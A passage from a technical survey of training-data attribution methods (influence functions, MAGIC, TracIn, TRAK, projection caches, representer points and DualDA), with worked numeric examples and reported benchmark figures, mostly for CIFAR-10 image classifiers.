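One table of averages covers all pairs of activations, and the other covers all pairs of output derivatives. A layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs needs 512² + 10² = 262,244 entries instead of 5,120² = 26.2 million. The inverse factors in the same way, so one can invert the two small tables instead of the large one, which takes roughly a thousandth of the operations. If one treats each patch of pixels under a convolutional filter as an input vector, the tables for the whole network in the running example have about 94 million entries and take up 376 megabytes.

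The factoring is exact only if activations and output derivatives vary independently. Suppose two examples have squared activations of 4 and 1 and squared output derivatives of 1 and 4. The average product is 4, but the product of the averages is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of the two tables, the directions that each table stretches without rotating. It partly corrects the error by measuring the average squared gradient along each combined direction instead of multiplying the two stretch factors. This adds only one number per weight, or 5,120 for the last layer. To apply the inverse to a test gradient, the user rotates the gradient into these directions, divides each component by its measured value plus the damping, and rotates the result back.

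| Method | Done once per network | Repeated for every test input |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | Nothing | A full pass over the training set at each step |
| LiSSA | Choice of scaling and damping | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products on batches |
| Arnoldi iteration | Finding the directions and projecting the training gradients | One gradient and its projection |
| EK-FAC | Averages, eigenvectors and corrected values | One gradient, two rotations and a division |

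*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster, and applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Computing the training gradients then became the bottleneck, and the search covered only a fraction of the training text. Processing several test inputs in one pass over the data shares this computation among them but doesn't remove it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples for a language model with EK-FAC. Bao and colleagues reduce the work by first selecting training texts similar in meaning to the query and computing gradients only for those. This can miss influential examples that look unrelated to the query, like the dog images that helped classify the fish.

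### Early findings of fragility

Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters; ResNet-18 has about 4,200 times as many. For the 100 training images with the greatest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether such results held for larger networks. For each network, they took two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and selected the 40 training images with the greatest estimated influence on each. They removed each selected image in turn, continued training from the final parameters for 6% of the original number of steps, and compared the changes in loss with the estimates.

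For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the rank correlation was 0.42 for the high-loss image and 0.26 for the median one. For ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.09. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, both were below 0.15. A correlation over 40 images has a standard error of about 0.15, so these figures are imprecise, and two test images are weak evidence about the other 9,998 in the CIFAR-10 test set. Training ResNet-18 without weight decay raised the correlation for the high-loss image to 0.69, although weight decay had greatly improved the estimates for smaller networks.

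Their results on a tiny network are more informative about the Hessian because they could calculate it exactly there. The exact matrix performed only marginally better than the stochastic estimate, whereas widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. A better solver would therefore have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

The retraining results were themselves unreliable on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs (passes over the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting one of 1.2 million pictures. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates.

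Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum from the one near the current parameters.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones, which ordinary retraining doesn't.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even if no example is missing.
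- The formula uses a straight-line approximation to a curved response.
- The solver only approximates the inverse.

They trained several kinds of network, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time, and measured how much each part changed the outputs. The first three parts dominated in every task. For most networks, the straight-line approximation and the solver each contributed at most a tenth as much. A more precise inverse Hessian would therefore barely have brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining.

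Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate how a network would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values, rather than how it would change if retrained without that example. They call this target the proximal Bregman response function and compute it with a short extra optimisation. For ResNet-20 on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.06 with retraining from scratch, 0.09 with retraining from the current parameters, and 0.76 with the proximal Bregman response function. With only 20 deletions, the first two correlations are indistinguishable from zero.

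That target may still suit a user who wants to know which examples the current network depends on locally, but it doesn't show that the network would have made a different prediction without them.

### Differentiating through training

A more recent method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), avoids the inverse Hessian by treating the whole training run as a function from the weights of the training examples to the loss on one test input. Every training step is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each example's weight.

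Suppose that training on the earlier numbers, 1, 2 and 6, starts at θ = 0 and stops after one gradient step of size 0.5. The average gradient is −3, so θ ends at 1.5. If the 6 has a weight of zero, the average gradient is −1 and θ ends at 0.5, a shift of −1. Differentiating the step with respect to the weight of the 6 gives 0.5 × 6/3 = 1, which correctly predicts this shift when the weight falls from one to zero. The influence formula would instead predict (1.5 − 6)/3 = −1.5, because it assumes that training reached the minimum.

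For a real network, MAGIC starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step, it calculates how the weight of each image in the batch affected the test loss, adds this to the image's score, and carries the gradient back to the previous step. One such pass scores all 50,000 training images for one test input.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on ResNet-9 by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining. Its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing method. Part of that gap may arise because the test fixed all randomness, while the older methods are designed to estimate typical behaviour. The advantage also shrinks as more data is removed, because the derivative describes only small changes. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test over ten seeds, MAGIC scored 0.91 with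 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For an explanation made up of five images, small removals matter most.

A replay takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes for ResNet-9 on one A100. For a single prediction, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, EK-FAC and TRAK (a method based on compressed gradients) take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But those two methods do most of their computation once, whereas MAGIC needs a new replay for every test input. MAGIC therefore loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 inputs, and explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 104 days on the same GPU.

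MAGIC also restricts how the network may be trained. The user must be able to reproduce the run exactly, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, which rules out most downloaded networks. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so the ResNet-9 in the test, for example, used a smooth form of pooling. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit whatever the network learned in those steps.

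### Fewer replays and longer runs

Chen and colleagues' methods need far fewer replays than there are test inputs. Because differentiation is linear, a replay that starts from any weighted sum of test gradients returns the same weighted sum of the scores. The methods choose informative sums and estimate each input's scores from the results. Each replay needs an additional forward pass through training to work out how much of each sum belongs to each input.

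For 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 1% removals, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 with 50 replays and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for 500 replays of MAGIC. MAGE instead aims to reproduce the complete table of scores. With 100 replays, its error was only 16% of the table's overall size, yet its LDS was 0.34. The overall error depends mostly on the test images with the largest scores, so it can be low even when the scores for many individual images are poor. This makes it an unreliable measure of how well a method explains each prediction.

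With longer training, a more basic problem is that the gradient MAGIC carries backwards can grow too large to store. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In an 86-million-parameter model, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% multiplies it by about 10⁵³, but the largest standard 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the scores finite but did not make them useful. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with 12 retrained subsets each, neither was distinguishable from chance.

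Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, attributed only the next 100 steps, and obtained an LDS of at least 0.86 in all four stretches they tested. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 for a 400-step stretch, although that test also used smaller batches.

The successful ResNet-9 experiment lasted only 600 steps. A more conventional CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. It is unclear whether MAGIC would remain accurate over that length. Attributing only the last 100 steps would cover at most 12,800 of the 50,000 images, so most of the training set could not appear in the explanation.

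Lee and colleagues also compared the scores of the same pieces of text across different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, even though the scores predicted the effects of retraining well within their own runs. Only a coarser pattern was consistent across runs, with worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces. If image classifiers behave similarly, an accurate list of five frogs for one trained network could be quite different from the list for another network trained on the same photographs.

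## Comparing stored gradients instead of inverting the Hessian

Leaving the inverse Hessian out of the influence formula reduces the score to the dot product of two gradients. Garima and colleagues justify that dot product differently in their method, TracIn, which follows the loss on the test input through training. TracIn therefore needs no matrix inversion and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. However, it needs a gradient for every training image, often at several points in training, and storing them becomes the main difficulty.

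### Adding up the training steps

Suppose training uses one image at a time. Each step changes the loss on the test input, and the ideal version of TracIn credits that change to the image used. The credits add up to the total fall in the loss. If the loss on a picture of a frog starts at 2.30, its value when the classifier gives ten classes equal probability, and ends at 0.36, the credits sum to 1.94.

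Measuring the loss on a test input after every step would require knowing that input before training starts. TracIn instead estimates each change in the loss as the learning rate (the step size) times the dot product of the gradients for the training image and the test input. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the assumption of one image per step unrealistic, because such training would be far too slow. For larger batches, TracIn attributes to each image the part of the estimated change that comes from its own gradient.

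Even so, a long training run has tens of thousands of steps. The practical version of TracIn uses only a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × training gradient · test gradient)

This formula treats the network as if it had visited every training image once at each checkpoint. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-56 on the set, and applied the formula to the network's last layer, using a checkpoint every 30 epochs. Sorting the images by self-influence put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. The checkpoint from epoch 30 detected more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and the one from epoch 150 detected more of the mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned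 these classes at different times.

### Using only the last checkpoint

Many users have only the final network, so they compute the dot product once, with the final parameters. This omits what the network learned from an image earlier in training. For two invented training images, the table gives the dot product of each image's gradient with the test gradient at three checkpoints, which have learning rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01.

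| Training image | Early | Middle | Last | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog that the network learns well | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2501 |
| Mislabelled image | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.063 |

The full sum ranks the frog first, but the last checkpoint alone ranks the mislabelled image first, by a factor of 30, because by then the network fits the frog and the frog's residual is almost zero. Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final parameters alone can be noisy. On the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the sum over all steps than the last checkpoint did.

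### Errors from the optimiser and from later steps

TracIn counts the effect of each training step when it happens, although later steps can undo it. With a loss of ½(θ − z)² and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step shrinks an earlier change in θ by 10%, so only 0.5% of the change remains after 50 steps. TracIn still counts the change in full. A related method, SGD-influence, corrects for this by multiplying the training gradient by (I − learning rate × Hessian) once for each later step.

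Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors of SGD-influence. They left one training example out of a single step, reran the rest of training, and compared the change in loss with the predicted change. The most important error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. SGD-influence and TracIn both assume plain gradient descent, but most developers of large models use AdamW, which scales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients. Some parameters therefore move much further than the plain dot product implies.

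Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula, AdamW-influence, that follows the optimiser's actual updates. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with a learning rate of 0.0001, it raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.12 to 0.51. For the language model GPT-2, with a learning rate of 0.00001, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. But matching the optimiser isn't always enough. When the digit network used a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation rose only from 0.02 to 0.09.

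Most of the remaining error came from assuming that the response to a small change is linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. Near the end of training, the corrected scores ranked the images within a batch almost perfectly. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a user could use it to find the least reliable scores.

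The optimiser probably matters less for the running case. Park and colleagues, for example, trained their CIFAR-10 networks using gradient descent with momentum, which spreads the effect of each gradient over several steps. Momentum multiplies the total effect by roughly the same factor for every image and every parameter, so it should change the ranking much less than AdamW does.

### Shrinking the gradients by random projection

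To answer many queries quickly, a user has to store the training gradients. In the running example, these take up 2.2 terabytes per checkpoint, so nine checkpoints would take up about 20 terabytes. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second would need more than seven minutes to read the gradients for one checkpoint.

Users who know all their test inputs in advance can avoid storing the gradients. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source attribution library with a mode that computes the training gradients in batches, compares them with a fixed set of queries and keeps only the scores. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the scores would take up 2 gigabytes. But any new test input requires another pass over the training set.

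Random projection makes a reusable cache practical by replacing each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers. In a simple version, each number comes from multiplying each of the gradient's 11 million entries by +1 or −1 at random and adding the results. The random signs are the same for every image.

Summing gradient entries with random signs roughly preserves dot products, because the errors tend to cancel. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 5. With random signs s and t, their sums are 3s + t and 2s − t, and the product of these sums is 5 − st. This is 4 if the signs agree and 6 if they differ, so the average is exactly 5. The products of entries in the same position are unchanged, since a sign multiplied by itself is 1, while the products of entries in different positions average out to zero.

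Averaging over k such numbers reduces the typical error to about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths. For k = 4,096, 1/√k is about 0.016, so a true cosine similarity of 0.5 would usually be estimated as between 0.48 and 0.52. Small similarities are harder to distinguish from noise. If most of the 50,000 training gradients were at right angles to the test gradient, the highest of their estimated cosines would still be about 0.07 by chance. A training image with a true cosine of 0.05 could therefore drop out of the top five.

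Storing 4,096 numbers per image takes about 0.8 gigabytes, roughly 2,700 times less than the full gradients. The random signs would fill 180 gigabytes at four bytes each, so Park and colleagues' program generates them as needed instead of storing them.

### TRAK

Matrix inversion also becomes practical again when the projected gradients are small. Park and colleagues' TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) approximates the network by a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier for which a good formula already exists for estimating the effect of removing a training example.

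Let p be the probability that the network gives to an example's correct class. TRAK works with the output

f = log(p / (1 − p))

which is useful because the cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + exp(−f)), exactly the loss of a logistic regression with two classes. For p = 0.7, f is 0.85 and the loss is 0.36, as before. This reduces a problem with ten classes to one with two, "correct" and "incorrect".

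TRAK then approximates f as a linear function of the parameters, close to their final values. In this approximation, the gradient of f takes the place of the input to the logistic regression. Random projection shrinks each gradient to a vector φ of k numbers, and the vectors for all the training images form the rows of a matrix Φ. The score of training image i is

score = φ(test)ᵀ × (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ × φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

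The last factor is 0.01 when the network assigns an image's correct class a probability of 0.99, and 0.95 when it assigns a probability of 0.05. This factor acts as the residual in the loss gradient, which is −(1 − p) times the gradient of f, so the formula is an influence function with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix would also weight each image by p(1 − p). Park and colleagues left out that weight because including it reduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 0.499 to 0.403 on CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10.

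Like the inverse Hessian, the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions that many training images share. On CIFAR-2, removing the inverse matrix from TRAK reduced the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056, while removing 1 − p reduced it only to 0.391. With k = 4,096, the matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes, compared with 484 terabytes for the full Hessian.

The argument that projection preserves dot products doesn't cover this inverse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that without damping, a projection can preserve all the scores only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. For a large network, that rank is about the number of training images, here 50,000. With damping λ, k needs to grow only with the effective dimension, which is the sum of c/(c + λ) over all directions, where c is the curvature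 in each direction. For example, four directions with curvatures 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have an effective dimension of about 2.5 when λ is 0.1.

TRAK has no damping, and Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10, so the theory doesn't guarantee its scores. A larger projection isn't always better, even when there is space for it. On CIFAR-2, the LDS rose with k up to a point and then fell. Park and colleagues suspect that a small projection has a regularising effect, which would partly replace the missing damping.

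### Averaging over several networks

Some differences between networks come only from the random seed and can't be attributed to the training data, so TRAK averages over several networks. Training each network on a random subset of the data, usually half, also gives near-duplicates more credit than leave-one-out does. The average approximates the mean effect of removing an image from many random subsets, which is close to what scores well on the LDS.

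Averaging over several networks greatly improves the scores. On CIFAR-2, the LDS rose from 0.096 with one network to 0.203 with five. On CIFAR-10, with 20 networks each, TRAK reached 0.271 and TracIn only 0.056. Part of TRAK's CIFAR-10 result comes from a final step that moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. This removes noise from the sum over thousands of images but doesn't change the order of the highest-scoring ones, so it can improve the LDS without improving the explanation.

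Training 100 networks to explain one takes a lot of compute, but some substitutes take less. Using 20 checkpoints from each of five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. In a test with a smaller projection, stopping all 100 runs after 10 epochs instead of 25 reduced the LDS from 0.308 to 0.265.

Storage grows with the number of networks. With k = 20,000 numbers per image, each network needs 4 gigabytes for CIFAR-10, so 20 networks need 80 gigabytes. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues used 15,000 numbers per image and up to 100 networks, for a total of up to 7.7 terabytes. Scores averaged across networks describe the training procedure rather than one particular network.

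### Faster projection and smaller caches

Recent methods reduce projection time, cache size, or both. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) keeps a random selection of each gradient's entries, 32,768 in its image experiments, then adds each one, with a random sign, to one of k totals. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 with k = 4,096, a standard fast projection took 48 seconds and gave an LDS of 0.450, while GraSS took 0.36 seconds and gave 0.436. Keeping 4,096 random entries and skipping the second step took about a tenth of a second and gave 0.412. Nobody has fully explained why such a crude method works so well.

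Faster projection doesn't help much once computing the gradients takes most of the time. For fully connected layers, where a gradient is a product of activations and output derivatives, an earlier method, LoGra, projects the two factors separately. A variant of GraSS for these layers compressed gradients 2.7 times as fast as LoGra on a language model with 8 billion parameters, but computing and saving the whole cache was only about 17% faster.

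For language models, the gradient cache can be too large to fit in memory, and loading it can then take most of the query time. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, tested LoGra on GPT-2 with 233,000 training texts. In the largest setting, a batch of queries took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading stored gradients. A smaller projection made queries faster but the scores worse. LoRIF reduces the loading time by storing an approximation of each layer's projected gradient matrix. In the simplest case, the approximation is the product of one column and one row, so a 64-by-64 matrix needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRIF also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix.

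| Method and setting | Cache (GiB) | LDS | Time for a batch of queries (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, small | 35.9 | 0.137 | 16.4 |
| LoGra, medium | 143.7 | 0.214 | 56.3 |
| LoGra, large | 574.9 | 0.312 | 211.1 |
| LoRIF, small | 4.1 | 0.139 | 2.9 |
| LoRIF, medium | 16.6 | 0.207 | 25.5 |
| LoRIF, large | 511.0 | 0.343 | 287.1 |

In the small and medium settings, LoRIF scored similarly to LoGra with about a ninth of the storage. Its best result needed nearly as much storage as LoGra's and more query time, so there is still a trade-off between quality and query time. Plain gradient dot products scored only 0.058 with a 575 GiB cache, which suggests that a large cache is of little use without some correction for curvature.

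The most recent of these methods, from Heo, Rosser and Kim's (2026) *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, chooses the directions to keep by analysing the training gradients instead of at random. For each layer, it stores only the sign of the gradient along each direction, which takes one bit, and a single number for the average size. On GPT-2, it achieved a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes per training example than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF did with 1,536. If it worked equally well for image classifiers, storing 4,096 directions for each CIFAR-10 image would take only about 26 megabytes in total. Preparation would hardly be faster, though. Building the cache for a 32-billion-parameter model took 0.247 seconds per example, compared with 0.278 for LoGra.

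All of these methods need an extra pass over the training set to compute the gradients. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids this pass by saving projected gradients during training, which computes them anyway. That requires planning ahead, so it doesn't help with a network that somebody else has already trained.

### What the last layer leaves out

Restricting the scores to the last layer is a simpler way to save time and space. In the running example, it keeps 5,120 of 11 million parameters, or about 0.05%. The network already computes the latent representation and the probabilities when it classifies an image, so there is no need to propagate derivatives back through the network, which is most of the work of computing a full gradient.

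Saving storage is a weaker reason for using only last-layer gradients than it used to be. Last-layer gradients stored as two factors take up about an eighth of the space of full gradients projected to 4,096 numbers, and their dot products are exact. But the projected gradients take up only 0.8 gigabytes, which fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory.

Restricting the gradients to the last layer removes any direct comparison of the earlier layers. For a network of fully connected layers, the dot product of two full gradients is a sum with one term per layer, and each term multiplies the similarity of the layer's inputs by the similarity of its output derivatives. The restriction keeps only the last term. If the network gives the same latent representation and the same probabilities to a test picture of a frog on a leaf and another of a frog in water, every training image has the same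 last-layer score for both pictures. The full gradients could still differ, because the leaf and the water produce different activations in earlier layers.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Park and colleagues compared TRAK on full gradients with a version that used only the last layer's latent representations, averaging each over 100 networks. The LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2. With a single network, the last-layer version scored 0.006, little better than chance. These figures measure how well the scores predict the results of retraining, so they don't directly show whether two frogs would get different explanations.

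Using only the last layer's gradient does little harm for some purposes. Garima and colleagues used only the last layer when they found most of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a task that depends heavily on the residual. If a user trains only a new last layer on top of an existing network, the other parameters never change, so the last-layer gradient is the full gradient for that training.

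## Using latent representations and last-layer surrogates

A last-layer gradient is the product of a residual and a latent representation. The simplest way to find similar training images is to ignore the residual and compare latent representations. Other methods refit the last layer as a surrogate whose raw class scores can be split into contributions from the training images. Both approaches are fast because neither needs to propagate derivatives back through the network.

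### Nearest neighbours in latent space

To prepare a nearest-neighbour search, the user runs the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through the trained ResNet-18 once and stores the 512 numbers that enter the last layer for each image. For each query, the user runs the test input through the network and compares its 512 numbers with those of each training image. The comparisons take about 26 million multiplications, less than 5% of the roughly 555 million the network needs to classify one image.

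The user can compare the vectors by dot product, cosine similarity or distance, and the choice affects how the training images are ranked. For a test input at (2, 1), the dot product ranks a training image at (4, 3) above one at (2, 0.8), with scores of 11 and 4.8, because it grows with vector length. Cosine similarity and distance both rank the second image first.

None of these formulas includes a class or the weights of the last layer. Swapping the last layer's rows for "frog" and "truck" would make the network label most frogs as trucks, but every image would keep the same nearest neighbours. Listing only neighbours from the predicted class makes the list match the prediction, but their order still doesn't depend on how the last layer uses the latent vector.

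*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* compares three ways of scoring training images against one CIFAR-10 test image. Euclidean distance didn't reflect the training images' classes, whereas influence functions and the paper's own scores both marked dogs as helpful and horses as harmful.

### Representer points

Representer point selection makes the scores depend on the class by refitting the last layer while keeping the earlier layers fixed. The refit adds an L2 penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the average loss:

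(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the weights is zero. The derivative of each image's loss is its last-layer gradient, so for the row Wₖ that belongs to class k,

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢₖhᵢ + 2λWₖ = 0

Solving for Wₖ and multiplying by the latent vector h of the test input gives the raw score for class k:

Wₖ · h = Σᵢ αᵢₖ(hᵢ · h), where αᵢₖ = −rᵢₖ / (2λn)

Each term in the sum is one training image's attribution score for class k. The score is the product of a training weight, α, and a dot product of latent representations.

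A model with a single weight w and squared loss ½(wh − y)² can be used to check the formula. Suppose two training examples have latent values 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 2, and λ is 1.25. The penalised loss is lowest at w = 0.5, where the residuals are −0.5 and −1. Since 2λn is 5, the training weights are 0.1 and 0.2. For a test input with latent value 3, the two contributions are 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2, which add up to the model's output of 1.5. Without the penalty, w would be 1 and both residuals would be zero, so the formula for the training weights would give 0/0.

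If the refit uses the true labels, each training image has a positive weight for its own class and negative weights for the others. ResNet-18 sets negative activations to zero before it averages them into the latent vector, so the dot products can't be negative. Every training image of a frog therefore counts towards "frog", and every other image counts against it. The weights are the same for every test input, which is one reason critics call these explanations class-level.

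The negative scores can help explain misclassifications. In a test on animal photographs, a ResNet-50 mistook 12 of 181 antelopes for deer. In all 12 cases, the training images that counted most against "antelope" included the same four, which showed antelopes but were labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. This suggests that the network had learned from such labels to discount small antelopes next to larger animals, though only retraining without such images could confirm it.

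Explaining the raw score instead of the loss also avoids a numerical problem. When a network is almost certain of a prediction, the gradient of the test loss is close to zero, and the influence scores shrink with it. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper, influence functions gave every training image a score of exactly zero for over 30% of test images, while representer scores did not have this problem. Refitting took about 7 seconds, and each test image then took 0.1 seconds.

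### Why the scores describe the refitted model

The decomposition holds only if the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to the last layer's weights is zero, as it is at a minimum. The original last layer usually doesn't meet this condition, because its training stopped early or used a different penalty. Its raw scores therefore don't equal the sum of the contributions, which explain the refitted model's prediction instead.

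Refitting to the labels could also change the predictions. For an already trained network, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* therefore recommends fitting the new last layer to the original network's probabilities. A smaller λ brings the two models closer together but can slow the fit.

This changes the meaning of the training weights, because the residual is the refitted probability minus the original one and no longer contains the label. Suppose the original network gives a training image of a frog a probability of 0.99 for "frog" and the refitted model gives it 0.97. With λ = 0.001 and 50,000 images, 2λn is 100, so the image's weight is 0.0002. A frog image that goes from 0.10 to 0.09 has a weight of only 0.0001, although both models misclassify it. If the refitted model is more confident than the original, a frog image can count as evidence against the class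 "frog".

The contributions add up exactly to the refitted model's raw score, but this doesn't show they are the right ones. A row of W has 512 numbers and there are 50,000 training images, so infinitely many sets of weights on the images produce the same row. Setting the derivative to zero picks one of these sets, and a different loss function could pick another.

### DualDA and support vectors

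With cross-entropy and the true labels, every training image has some weight, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) instead replaced the last layer with a multiclass support vector machine, a classifier that gives no weight to training images it classifies by a wide enough margin. They renamed the method DualDA in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025) and added XDA, which marks the relevant parts of each image.

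The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero if the raw score for the true class exceeds every other raw score by at least 1. Otherwise, the loss is the amount by which the lead falls short of 1. The fit minimises

½‖W‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

where C sets the importance of the losses relative to the penalty.

Setting the derivative to zero again expresses each row of W as a sum over training images. An image that clears the margin has a loss of zero and drops out. An image inside the margin adds C times its latent vector to the row for its own class and subtracts the same amount from the row for the highest-scoring other class. The raw score for "frog" is therefore

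C × (sum of hᵢ · h over frogs inside the margin) − C × (sum of hᵢ · h over other images inside the margin whose closest competitor is "frog")

An image exactly on the margin can have any weight between 0 and C. The images with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

Suppose a training example of a frog has raw scores of 3, 0.5 and 0.2 for frog, cat and deer. The frog score leads by 2.5, so the example's weight is zero. For a second frog example, with scores of 2, 1.6 and 0.3, the frog score leads by only 0.4. This example's weight is C for "frog", −C for "cat" and zero for "deer".

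To justify their choice of surrogate, Yolcu and colleagues cite a proof that, for some kinds of network, training with cross-entropy leads to the same solution as maximising the margin. One condition is that the model can separate the classes perfectly, but on CIFAR-10, with C = 0.001, their surrogate classified only 88.2% of the training images correctly.

That figure also implies that at least about 5,900 of the 50,000 training images were support vectors, because every misclassified image lies inside the margin, as does any image that the surrogate classified correctly by a small margin. The scores are sparse, but thousands of them are still non-zero, far more than a user can look at.

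Sparsity also limits which images can appear in an explanation. A typical frog image that clears the margin scores zero for every test input, even a nearly identical one. The support vectors are borderline or misclassified images. Yolcu and colleagues mention another type of classifier that may select more representative examples, but leave open whether that would be an improvement.

### What C does

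When C is very small, the penalty keeps all the raw scores so close to zero that no image clears the margin. Every frog image then has the same weight, C, for "frog", so DualDA ranks the frog images by latent dot product alone, as a nearest-neighbour search by dot product within the class would. Increasing C lets more images clear the margin, which leaves fewer support vectors but makes the fit slower.

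Yolcu and colleagues measured the time and accuracy of the fit for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using an ordinary processor:

| C | Fitting time (minutes) | Test accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.1 | 83.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 84.2% |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 85.8% |
| 1 | 70 | 86.0% |
| 100 | 3,668 | 86.2% |

They recommended a value around 0.001, since the number of support vectors hardly fell beyond that point. Raising it to 100 added two percentage points of accuracy but took two and a half days instead of less than a minute.

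The best value of C also depends on the purpose. On handwritten digits, DualDA failed the shortcut test with C at 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, but got a perfect score at 10⁻⁹. Reducing sparsity also raised its score on the identical subclass test from 0.72 to 0.96. In both cases, DualDA did better at settings where it behaves much like a nearest-neighbour search within the class. But on CIFAR-10, C made little difference to the subclass score.

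### Agreement with influence functions

Yolcu and colleagues prove that DualDA's scores match the influence functions of the support vector machine, up to a positive constant. The inverse Hessian, which causes most of the difficulty for whole networks, has no effect here because the hinge loss is piecewise linear and all the curvature comes from ½‖W‖², whose Hessian is the identity matrix. The influence of a training example of a frog inside the margin on the raw score for "frog" is therefore C(hᵢ · h).

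The proof excludes images exactly on the margin, where the hinge loss has a kink. Yolcu and colleagues expect only a few such images, but if the classes are perfectly separable and C is large enough, all the support vectors lie on the margin, so the theorem covers only images with a score of zero. The theorem also treats the latent vectors as fixed, so it doesn't cover retraining the whole network without an image.

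### How closely the surrogates match the network

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* reports a Pearson correlation of almost 1 between the refitted model's probabilities and those of the original, a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. If two models always chose the same class but gave it unrelated probabilities between 0.9 and 1, the correlation over all ten classes would still be about 0.999.

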